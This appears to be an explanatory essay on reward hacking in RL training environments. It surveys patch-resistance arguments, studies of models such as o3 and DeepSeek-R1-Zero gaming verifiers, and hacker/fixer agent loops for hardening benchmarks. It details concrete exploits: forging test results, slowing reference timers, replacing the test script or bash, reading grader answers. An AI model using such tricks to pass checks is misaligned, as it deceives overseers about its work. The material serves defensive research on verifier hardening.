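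Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls problems "patch-resistant" when simple fixes tend to move them elsewhere, and traces them to two sources. One is a strategy that helps with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. If the programmers penalize an AI for deleting its shutdown code, the AI writes a program that restarts it after shutdown. The other is desired behavior that is too complicated for a simple rule to capture. Most environment flaws resemble the second, since passing the tests is a simple stand-in for working correctly.

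Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such problems are unsolvable. His historical example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Early AI researchers tried to represent this kind of reasoning with formal logic and kept having to add special cases. Causal models later handled it compactly. He concludes that endless patching means the designer has the wrong structure, and he warns that anything a team patched until it worked will probably break when the AI becomes much more capable. An RL policy becomes more capable during training, so a check that held in the first week may fail in the third.

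### The options nobody considered

The patching story starts after someone has noticed the bad behavior. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* deals with the earlier mistake of choosing the goal. A programmer considers a set of options Πₙ and finds that π₁, a good one, scores highest. The AI searches a larger set Πₘ, which contains an option π₀ that the programmer never considered. With R for the reward and V for what the designer wants, the trouble arises when:

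E[R | π₀] > E[R | π₁]  while  E[V | π₀] is much lower than E[V | π₁]

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a 2009 talk that an AI should maximize how much better it becomes at compressing what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an AI would score higher by having a device encrypt long strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted strings would look like noise until the key made them trivial to compress.

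That exchange was a thought experiment. The usual real example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an RL agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. These rewards can change which behavior scores best overall.

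CoastRunners shows that an optimizer can find what designers overlooked, but it isn't a test of threat modeling. OpenAI describes making an assumption about the score but doesn't describe a review that tried to break that assumption. A reviewer who asked whether a player could collect the same points twice might well have found the loop, since the targets visibly return.

People may overlook such options for systematic reasons. *Missing the weird alternative*, a companion article to the Arbital pages, suggests that the mind filters out plans the thinker would dislike. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, doesn't consider dynamite. People may also skip plans that break familiar patterns, or stop searching once they have found one agreeable way to raise the score. The article describes all this as speculative and raises the objection that chess players regularly find moves they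 would hate their opponent to make. It answers that seeing the board from the other side takes a deliberate step, which people can forget. An attack tree makes that step routine by putting the attacker's goal at the root, so this part of the sceptic's case is also an argument for threat modeling.

### Fewer assumptions instead of more defenses

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". She contrasts it with looking for the assumptions in the argument that a system is safe and removing as many of them as possible.

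Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why Amber should stop at one key instead of hiding seven. The extra keys add little, because an attacker who has read the file and one key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that let him in. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one. The system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

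Coral still protects the file, in case the hash has a hidden weakness. She also calls adversarial reasoning mandatory and says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. She objects to making a list of blocked attacks the main defense. Where possible, she prefers to approve a set of permitted actions and refuse everything else. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also recommends whitelisting strategies over blacklisting them.

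Forbidding the policy from editing the reward file is like hiding a password file. Hashing the passwords is more like designing the environment so that nothing the policy writes can become the reward by any route. This design works well against tampering. It is harder to see what the equivalent of hashing would be for a weak set of tests, because the verifier has to rely on some evidence that the code is right.

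In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral allows that a smart person with only ordinary paranoia might secure a very simple internet system by looking up standard practice and using well-checked software. She worries about novel systems that have no standard practice. RL environments have elements of both. Engineers have long experience isolating containers, but a new task needs a new definition of success.

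### A rare exploit in a large run

Coral also uses numbers to explain why attackers differ from accidents. A program that reads one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one deliberately. Coral tells Amber that the danger is any process that selects for the misbehavior, not only an intelligent adversary.

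A training run lies between blind chance and deliberate attack. Let p be the probability that one rollout uses a particular exploit. If p stays constant and rollouts are independent, the chance that N rollouts include it at least once is:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of N rollouts has probability p of a hit, the expected number of hits is Np. *MiMo-V2.6* reports training steps of 1,568 prompts with sixteen rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. Thirty such steps would produce about 750,000 rollouts. If p is 1 in 100,000, the expected number of hits is about 7.5, and the chance of at least one is 99.94%.

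| Attempts | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 750,000 | 7.5 | 99.94% |

A human team that made 500 attempts at random would almost certainly miss this exploit. To reach a 95% chance, it would need about 300,000 attempts, which at ten minutes each is 25 years of full-time work for one person. But reviewers don't have to work at random. Someone who reads the verifier's code might see the flaw in an afternoon, however rarely a policy would stumble on it. (In practice nobody knows p beforehand, and estimating it from samples is a separate problem.)

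The calculation also assumes that every rollout has access to the exploit, which is roughly true of a flaw in a test runner that all the tasks share. If the flaw affects only one task, and that task appears once, the policy gets only sixteen attempts and the chance of a hit falls to 0.016%. A large run is therefore most dangerous when it contains shared flaws, which a reviewer can also fix once for every task.

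An exploit with p = 1 in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in the same run. RL can reinforce only what the policy does in some rollout, so it doesn't search every possible behavior. However, p can change as the policy gets better at programming in general, and a model that reasons about how the verifier works may try an exploit that random commands would never produce.

### From one hit to a habit

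Seven hits in 750,000 rollouts would hardly affect results on their own, but the RL update reinforces them. When a hack is the only success in a group of sixteen rollouts, it gets an advantage of 15/16, and each of the others gets −1/16. Some RL methods also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here √15/16, or about 0.24, which raises the hack's advantage to √15, or about 3.9. Under these methods, if half the group succeeded, each success would get an advantage of only 1.

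The way trainers select data can strengthen the effect. Xiaomi discards groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, because they offer no contrast to learn from. A task that is too hard for the policy would normally be discarded, but a single successful hack keeps it in the batch. On an easy task where the other fifteen rollouts in a group of sixteen succeed honestly, the same hack means that every rollout passes, so the group is discarded. Rare exploits therefore have the most influence on tasks that the policy can't yet do.

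How fast a habit forms depends on how much each hit raises p. Suppose p doubles after every training step that contains at least one hit. At first, only one step in four or five contains a hit. Raising p from 1 in 100,000 to about 8% takes thirteen doublings, which would need about 19 steps on average, 11 of them for the first five doublings. If each step with a hit raised p by only 10%, the same increase would take at least 95 steps, which is longer than the whole run.

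Both growth rates are invented, and the real one is hard to estimate. An update reinforces everything in the successful rollout, including many ordinary commands unrelated to the trick. A trick learned on one task may not work on others, and rollouts in the batch that succeed honestly may push the policy away from it. The arithmetic implies that the exploit will almost certainly appear, but whether it spreads depends on the training method and the tasks.

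Designers can also step in after the model finds a hack and before the update reinforces it. Xiaomi uses an AI grader to detect hacks during training, and sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before calculating the group's advantages. In the group of sixteen, all the rewards are then zero, so the update doesn't reinforce the hack. This works even if nobody predicted the exploit, as long as the grader recognizes it when it happens.

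### Two sibling models

The sceptic's argument predicts that RL will make models more likely to exploit a flawed evaluation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The tasks involved data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Models worked with a command line and Python for up to 15 minutes. A grader outside the workspace checked their answers, and a separate rule-based check searched the logs for six categories of exploit.

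In one task, a model has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grader data, copied the answers from it and finished in two calls. In another task, a model has to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, which never loaded the classifier, and submitted plausible numbers with an empty file.

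The most relevant comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model. V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families, ranging from 12.1% to 15.8%, compared with 0.4% to 0.8% for V3.

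Thaman treats this as an observational comparison because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training. Some of the gap may come from V3 learning to behave well from examples, rather than from R1-Zero learning to cheat through RL. The rates for individual families also look more precise than the design allows. A rate of 0.4% needs more than 200 observations, but the paper describes ten instances of six steps in each family, plus a few dozen longer chains per model. The overall gap is large enough that this problem doesn't cast doubt on it.

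The other models show that heavy use of RL doesn't by itself determine how often a model exploits its environment. The exploit rate was 11.8% for o3 and 0.9% for GPT-4o, which fits the sceptic's prediction. But Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined RL with other methods, had no detected exploits on the standard tasks. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the available exploits unchanged, the rate rose to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero, and it fell for no model. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder versions. Shortcuts seem to become more attractive as honest work gets longer, much as rare hacks have more influence on tasks that the policy usually fails.

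### Hardening as a reply to the sceptic

Thaman then changed the environment in four ways, separately and together. Reduced file access removed grader data from the places a model could read. Randomized outputs gave each task unpredictable file names or codes that the model had to carry through its work. Step verification checked that the model had done the intermediate steps. Hardened boundaries moved grading outside the workspace, protected the grader's files and rejected malformed answers.

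| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | 5.2% |
| Step verification | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four changes together cut exploits by 88%, while the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Their separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the combined reduction of 5.7. This counts against a strong version of the nearest-neighbor argument, in which models switch to another exploit whenever one becomes unavailable. If that were happening, each change would have achieved little by itself, and the four together would have achieved much more than the sum of their separate effects.

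The models were not learning during the test, however. A policy in training would make many more attempts and be rewarded for finding an exploit similar to a blocked one. If 0.8% of 750,000 training rollouts still contained an exploit, that would be 6,000 rollouts, although some of the exploits Thaman counts are failed attempts that would earn no reward. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve, and describes the measured rates as lower bounds because the detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

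### Counting paths and counting exploits

The number of possible behaviors suggests a simpler argument against lists. If a policy chooses among 20 sensible commands at each of 50 steps, there are 20⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) possible sequences. Each additional step multiplies the total by 20. If the number of exploits grew at the same rate, a list that covered short tasks would be useless for long ones.

But most of these sequences are equivalent in the reward they earn. A policy that reads ten files before making an edit can read them in 3,628,800 orders and submit the same patch. The verifier scores the patch, so all those sequences get the same reward. Many patches are equivalent too, such as the many versions of conftest.py that would mark every test as passed.

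We can count assumptions instead. Suppose the reward is trustworthy as long as four assumptions hold: the policy can't affect the test report except through the code's behavior, the tests are the original ones, the answer isn't available anywhere, and the tests reject wrong code. An exploit must break at least one of them, and they can fail in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, whether a rollout has 50 steps or 500. New tools, services and data sources add assumptions. More steps alone don't, although they give the policy more time to carry out a complicated exploit.

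Coral's seven keys also show that the number of locks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses, because an attacker who can read the disk directly gets past all of them.

Thaman's results for longer tasks are consistent with this reply but don't prove it. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose at three and four, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The fifth task is the first that models can't check for themselves, which Thaman thinks explains the jump. The rates measure how often models cheat, though, not how many ways of cheating exist, and each model attempted only five chains of each length.

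*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* compares the reward function a designer optimizes with one that expresses what the designer wants. It calls the pair "unhackable" if raising the expected value of the first can never lower that of the second. When the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including a random one, the pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, meaning that it gives every outcome the same reward. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Designers therefore can't expect a verifier to be safe against every conceivable policy, but restricting what the policy can do may help. They can't use the theorem to determine whether a given verifier is safe, or whether training would find the bad policies that exist.

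*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the kind of error also matters. It studies training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting model. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty keeps improving the results. The reward models it measured looked light-tailed. The result concerns rewards with no upper limit, so it doesn't transfer directly to a verifier that returns 0 or 1, but it is evidence against the idea that optimizing an imperfect reward always ends badly.

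The path-counting argument is stronger against weak tests, because the ways to be wrong are then not equivalent. Take a function that should return the right answer for each of 365 dates, and a verifier that tests 20 of them. Each of the other 345 answers can be right or wrong, so the tests accept at least 2³⁴⁵ − 1 faulty functions, more than 10¹⁰³, and each fails on a different set of dates. The designer can reject all of them by testing all 365 dates against a trusted calendar. But a function that reads a kilobyte of text has too many possible inputs to test them all, and most programming tasks have no trusted set of answers to compare with.

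## The case for letting AI agents do the listing

Human reviewers can't make as many attempts as a policy in training, but AI agents can work in parallel around the clock, and they can read code, guess how a verifier works and test the guess. Some researchers therefore want designers to tell an AI agent, before training starts, to earn the reward without doing the task. Each success is an abuse case with a working demonstration, and people review these cases instead of trying to imagine them.

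McDermott and Fox wanted testers whose skills and resources matched the attacker's. If the attacker is a language model, another language model is the closest match a designer can get.

### What hacker agents found in five benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues tried this on five public collections of command-line tasks, including Terminal-Bench and SETA, the source of the virtual-display task. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as hacker agents. They gave each agent the task description and told it to look for shortcuts past the verifier, but didn't let it read the verifier's code. The agents earned the reward in 4,848 attempts. A language model judged 3,632 of these (75%) to be hacks and the rest to be honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a flagged hack and found no false alarms. By their count, 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable.

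Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published the hacks as a dataset and sorted them by strategy. About 62% passed the tests without implementing any real logic, and 29% made up the expected output without computing it. Only 12% replaced or altered system programs. (One hack can fall into several categories.)

For example, one task asked for a program that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports on their health. The agent noticed that the test files had names like "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so its program ignored the data and used the filename instead. Another task asked for a new setting that would make a service wait for its data disk before starting. The agent added the setting as a comment, which does nothing, but the verifier passed the solution because it only searched the file for the text.

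These hacks don't violate any permissions, and if they are listed only by class, someone still has to look for them in each task's tests. Hacker agents can do this for well over a thousand tasks.

According to *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), contributors to Terminal-Bench spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks. The hacker agents still beat the verifiers of 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

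An audit's results also depend on the agent. In the attempts that Bercovich and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly 42% of the time, despite its instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 2% of the time. An honest solution doesn't show whether the verifier has a gap, so an agent that often works honestly needs more attempts to test the verifier as thoroughly.

### Why the count rose from 323 to 409

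*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., October 2026) reported more hackable tasks from what appears to be the same audit. The three models, the 4,848 rewarded attempts and the 3,632 hacks all match.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Hackable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| of which in SETA | 238 | 238 |
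| of which in the Terminal-Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

The number of audited tasks changed from 1,968 to 1,860 because Bercovich and colleagues list 108 overlaps between the collections, and the lower figure counts each shared task once. The June paper removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total, so its share of hackable tasks should have been about 17%.

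The number of hackable tasks is harder to explain. All 86 additional tasks are in the Terminal-Bench family, and neither paper explains why they appear. Double counting can't be the reason, because Bercovich and colleagues reach only 348 hackable tasks even when they count shared tasks twice. In the first stage of their audit, only 395 tasks showed any sign of a hack, also fewer than 409. They confirmed 331 of those in a second stage and attribute the 3,632 hacks to these 331. The October paper may have used hacks from outside the published set, applied a different definition of a hackable task, or made a mistake.

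The figure for SETA is the firmest, since both papers count 238 of its 1,376 tasks (17%) as hackable. For the other collections, the share is either 18% or 35%. In all of them, a task counts as hackable if a model told to cheat managed to do so, which doesn't show that a policy in training would cheat.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Finding hacks is only useful if someone repairs the verifiers. Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs too, using three agents in separate containers. The hacker attacks the verifier, the fixer repairs it, and the solver does the task honestly.

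1. **Precheck.** The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers drop the task, because they would have no way to tell whether a later patch had made it impossible.
2. **Attack.** The hacker has three attempts to earn the reward without solving the task. After a failed attempt, it gets a summary of what it tried and the verifier's output. If all three attempts fail, the loop labels the task "robust" against this hacker and stops.
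3. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the hack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the tests or the container's setup. It can't change the task's instructions. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it makes no patch.
4. **Validate.** The solver attempts the patched task once. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the solver's log, so that the fixer can try again to block the same hack.
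5. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the new verifier, for up to ten rounds.

Without the solver, a fixer could stop every hack by writing a verifier that rejects everything. Each round forces the hacker to look for a new exploit, since its last one no longer works. This is the cycle of patches and near neighbors that Yudkowsky describes, but it happens before training, when a successful exploit uses only computing time. The researchers estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model use for all their hardening runs and tests.

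### Why the hacker may read the verifier

There are three kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker knows. In a blind attack, the attacker has only the task description and the workspace. In a hinted attack, it also gets a description of a known exploit, which it has to adapt to the task. In a verifier-aware attack, it can read the verifier's source code.

Zhong and colleagues want to defend against blind attacks, because a policy in training usually can't see the verifier's code, but they let their own hacker read it. A patch that removes a flaw should also stop a blind attacker, however the hacker found the flaw. Reading the code also helps a weaker, cheaper model find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise find first. The researchers told the hacker to ignore exploits that nobody could plausibly discover without the code, such as overwriting an internal variable by name. They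 also recommend removing access to the code after the eighth round, so that the last rounds resemble the real threat.

Their best example comes from KernelBench, which asks agents to write kernels, or programs that run on a graphics processor. A kernel must give the same output as a reference program and run faster. The reward is the speedup:

speedup = reference time / kernel time

On a task called 3D average pooling, a verifier-aware hacker cheated by slowing down the reference program, rather than by the obvious method of making its own kernel's time look shorter. It found the reference program with `gc.get_objects()`, a Python function that lists objects in memory, and changed it to do pointless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times.

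Verifier-aware hackers used this exploit successfully twice, but none of 49 blind attempts on the same task found it. This suggests that access to the code helps, although the researchers note that a blind hacker could in principle have found the exploit by thinking about the formula. A human reviewer could have too, by asking which numbers in the formula the submitted code can affect.

A policy might still find the exploit despite this result. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per attempt (at 95% confidence), and a training run makes far more than 49 attempts.

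### Sharing fixes between tasks

All KernelBench tasks use the same timing code. A submission can replace the Python function that reads the clock with one that always returns zero, which makes the speedup infinite on every task. If the loop treated 100 tasks separately, 100 fixers would have to write the same patch.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this with a shared defense pool, a code repository that all the fixers can read and add to. It starts with the verifier from one task. Fixers add only patches that would make sense for other tasks, such as a check for tampering with the clock. When the pool has new patches, a task's next round skips the attack and its fixer merges them into the local verifier. The round after that must include an attack, so every task keeps contributing its own exploits.

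Over 14 rounds on KernelBench, fixers from 45 tasks made 171 additions to the pool. The final verifier for task 001, a matrix multiplication, contains defenses from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer wrote. One defense makes the random inputs unpredictable. Another runs the reference and the submission in separate processes, which helps against attacks like the one on the reference program.

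The pool is useful only where tasks share evaluation code. It can block the fake clock everywhere, but it can't help with a disk-health task whose filenames reveal the answers.

### Results on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 easiest tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested task 001's verifier against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the hinted attacks, they took 15 exploits from public reports and asked for nine attempts at each, which gave 133 usable submissions. They also collected 49 blind attacks and 49 honest attempts. They counted an attack as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12x.

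| Verifier | Hinted attacks that worked | Blind attacks that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loop's final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. One of the fixer's defenses had broken `load_inline`, a standard PyTorch function that most real submissions use. Validation didn't detect this because, to save money, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference solution instead of a solver agent, and the reference solution never calls `load_inline`.

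In round 11, a fixer happened to test its work with a submission that used `load_inline`, saw the submission fail and narrowed the defense. The share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed rose to 94%. In the next two rounds, the fixer undid this repair by merging the broad version back in from the pool, so a shared pool can evidently spread mistakes as well as fixes.

The "relaxed" rows show the verifier after one more repair. The researchers gave the fixer an honest submission that had failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass, then applied the same changes to the earlier versions. They didn't show the fixer the exploits used for testing. The headline result of 0% with 98% of honest attempts accepted therefore depends on a step outside the loop.

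This also helps to explain why the relaxed verifier was much easier to hack in round 5 than in round 2, despite having more patches. Before the researchers relaxed it, the round 5 verifier blocked nearly all the same attacks but accepted no honest work. It probably blocked many of them only because it rejected almost everything, so they succeeded once honest kernels could pass. By round 8, the attacks failed even with the checks relaxed. A designer who looked only at attack success rates would have missed the difference between rounds 5 and 8, since the unrelaxed verifier blocked nearly every attack in both.

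The researchers also tried the loop without its two additions, and tested the results against Claude Opus 4.7 as well.

| Loop | Gemini, hinted | Gemini, blind | Opus, hinted | Opus, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind hacker, no pool | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind hacker, pool | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, no pool | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
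| Verifier-aware hacker, pool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Either addition alone produces most of the improvement. The basic loop did not change Opus's success rate, yet by round 2 it had labeled the task robust because its hacker agent had stopped finding exploits. The full loop was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped it after 14 rounds. A hacker agent's failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially if the agent was attacking blind.

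The test is also limited as a guide to training because the researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because a blind attacker with no feedback would submit the same thing each time. But a policy in training gets feedback and could use it to adapt to the hardened verifier.

### Results on Terminal-Bench

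Terminal-Bench is a harder test because its tasks have less in common. Zhong and colleagues started with 100 tasks and kept the 77 that a solver agent, also Gemini 3 Flash, could do. This time the solver checked the patches. For each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro then tried eight known exploits once each and made three blind attacks and three honest attempts.

Blind attacks succeeded 39% of the time before hardening and 17% afterward. The share of tasks where at least one of three blind attacks succeeded dropped from 56% to 30%. The success rate of hinted attacks dropped only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%.

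Some of the successful "attacks" were honest solutions. The improvement doesn't depend on them, because the blind success rate still fell from 32% to 13% when only the attacks that a language model judged to be hacks were counted.

Human researchers had discovered all eight known exploits, which take over programs or files that the verifier relies on. In the most successful one, the agent leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with one that writes a passing reward. This worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterward. At least one of the eight exploits still worked on 92% of the hardened tasks. Zhong and colleagues say that some human discoveries take creative leaps that agents currently miss, and that their defenses are much better at stopping attacks that agents devise.

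The versions of the loop also differed more here. (The figures for the original tasks differ slightly from those above because they combine three sets of tests.)

| Loop | Hinted attacks | Blind attacks | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Blind hacker, pool | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, no pool | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Verifier-aware hacker, pool | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

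With a blind hacker, hardening seems to have made the known exploits work slightly more often. The increase grows to 7.8 percentage points when the researchers count only attempts that the judge called hacks. They think the blind hacker never tried to replace system programs, so the fixer never defended against that. The fixer's other patches added more shell commands to the verifier, which gave the known exploits more commands to take over.

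The strongest defense also rejected more honest work than any other. In one task, the agent must debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Hackers had faked the signal that the model had finished learning, so the fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with a reference. The test stopped the fakes but also rejected honest repairs that added regularization, a common technique that changes the gradients. In a training environment, such a patch would teach the policy to avoid a legitimate method.

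### What limits the hacker

Zhong and colleagues concede that the loop can defend only against exploits its hacker finds. They consider this less of a problem when the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, since both should tend to find the same exploits. That is probably true at the start of training, but the policy keeps changing while the hacker stays the same. The researchers suggest updating the hacker periodically, which would help.

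The loop is also limited to 30 attempts per task, three in each of ten rounds. That is more than the sixteen rollouts Xiaomi's policy makes each time a task comes up in training, but the policy has the advantage in finding a flaw that all tasks share. Hackers working on 100 tasks would make at most 3,000 attempts, while Xiaomi's policy makes about 25,000 in a single training step. The hackers have to make up the difference by reading the code and learning from their failures.

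### Screening a full-scale training run

Xiaomi used a hacker agent to prepare for training its MiMo models. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how the team gave the agent examples of leaks from early experiments, such as solutions that the policy had recovered from cached files or a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent checked every environment for these leaks and looked for new routes.

The agent found many routes that the team had not seen during training and had missed in its cleanup. The team closed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more. The team repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

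This approach combined a human list of known leaks with an automated search. The list gave the agent a place to start, and the agent then showed that the list was incomplete.

Xiaomi also looked for weak tests, which an agent searching for leaks could miss. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts and compared its verdicts with the rewards. A wrong solution that passed suggested that the tests were too weak, and a correct one that failed suggested that they were too strict. This check starts with ordinary attempts, so it can catch errors that nobody was trying to exploit.

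The team kept auditing rollouts during training because the policy might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed. The team used its findings to improve the environments. A grader also removed the reward from confirmed hacks. The share of rollouts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models.

That is a low rate, but 2% of a 25,000-rollout step would be 500 rollouts. It is also hard to know how much the hack agent contributed to the low rate, because Xiaomi had also cut off network access, told the policy not to look up existing solutions, and added earlier training examples in which the model notices that it is cheating and changes its approach.

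The figure also counts only the hacks that the grader caught. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could detect hacks in a record of an agent's work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions. Xiaomi's grader may do better, because it can run tests and compare all the attempts at a task. But a policy that cheats without mentioning it would be harder to catch.

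### What people still have to do

Hacker agents record particular hacks, but someone still has to work out why each one succeeded. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich, who also worked on the audit and the loop, asks reviewers to decide whether the fault lies in the test, the environment's setup, or the harness that every task uses. The answer determines whether a repair protects one task or all of them. He also tells reviewers to rerun the normal solution after each repair, because a fixer can make a task impossible.

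Bercovich doesn't think a language model can take over this review yet. In one case, an AI judge flagged a task's instructions as incomplete because a test assumed a person was less than three meters tall. He also warns authors against using AI to answer AI feedback, since the task then tends to satisfy the reviewer while becoming more artificial. He wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have built tasks before. An earlier version of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, and they could tidy up a task without noticing that the idea behind it was flawed.

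Even a reviewer who understands a hack may be unable to fix it by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file with `shred`, which overwrites the data several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test there can detect whether the agent overwrote the data. Zhong and colleagues say that tasks like this need different evaluation infrastructure. The program that waits for the test script is a similar problem, because it works only if the tests run in the container the agent has just used. When Zeng and colleagues built the next version of the loop, they moved the verifier into a separate container before the hacker made its first attempt.

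## The case for redesigning the boundary instead of listing attacks

A reviewer who draws the bug-repair environment as a data flow diagram will see that the policy's code runs in the same container as the tests. She could list the ways to forge the test results, or move the boundary so that the policy can't reach those results. People who favor redesign think the list is useful mainly for showing where the boundary belongs. Once it is there, designers can ignore most of the attacks on the list. Shostack's order of preference for mitigations starts with redesign, which fits this view.

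In the attack tree for the virtual-display task, for example, all the branches depend on one shared condition. Removing that condition blocks every attack in the tree, however long the policy searches.

The argument requires the boundary to hold, and it covers only exploits that need to cross it. Researchers have now tested both points.

### Patching ten benchmarks without moving anything

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack, their auditing agent, to test whether patches alone are enough. They gave a coding agent BenchJack's working exploits and notes on the flaws, and asked it to patch the benchmarks. The original exploits then failed almost everywhere. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten.

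| Benchmark | Hackable before | Hackable after one patch | What the new exploit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 | One answer containing every number up to 999 |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 | Waiting a few steps, then declaring the task impossible |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 | Fake programs in the container where checks run |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 | Test configuration files in subfolders, or a fake Python |
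| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 | Altering a library that the grader also uses |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | A hook hidden in the project's own code |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 | Fake tools, padded to look large |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 | A fake command shell |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 | Public data with the original row numbers |
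| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | A reward file written in advance |

Some of the failed patches were clever. On Terminal-Bench, one made the harness print a secret random code before and after the test results, so that the policy couldn't pass off its own text as the harness's output. The new exploit replaced bash, the shell that runs the test script, with a program that prints a passing result, so the harness printed its secret code around the forged result.

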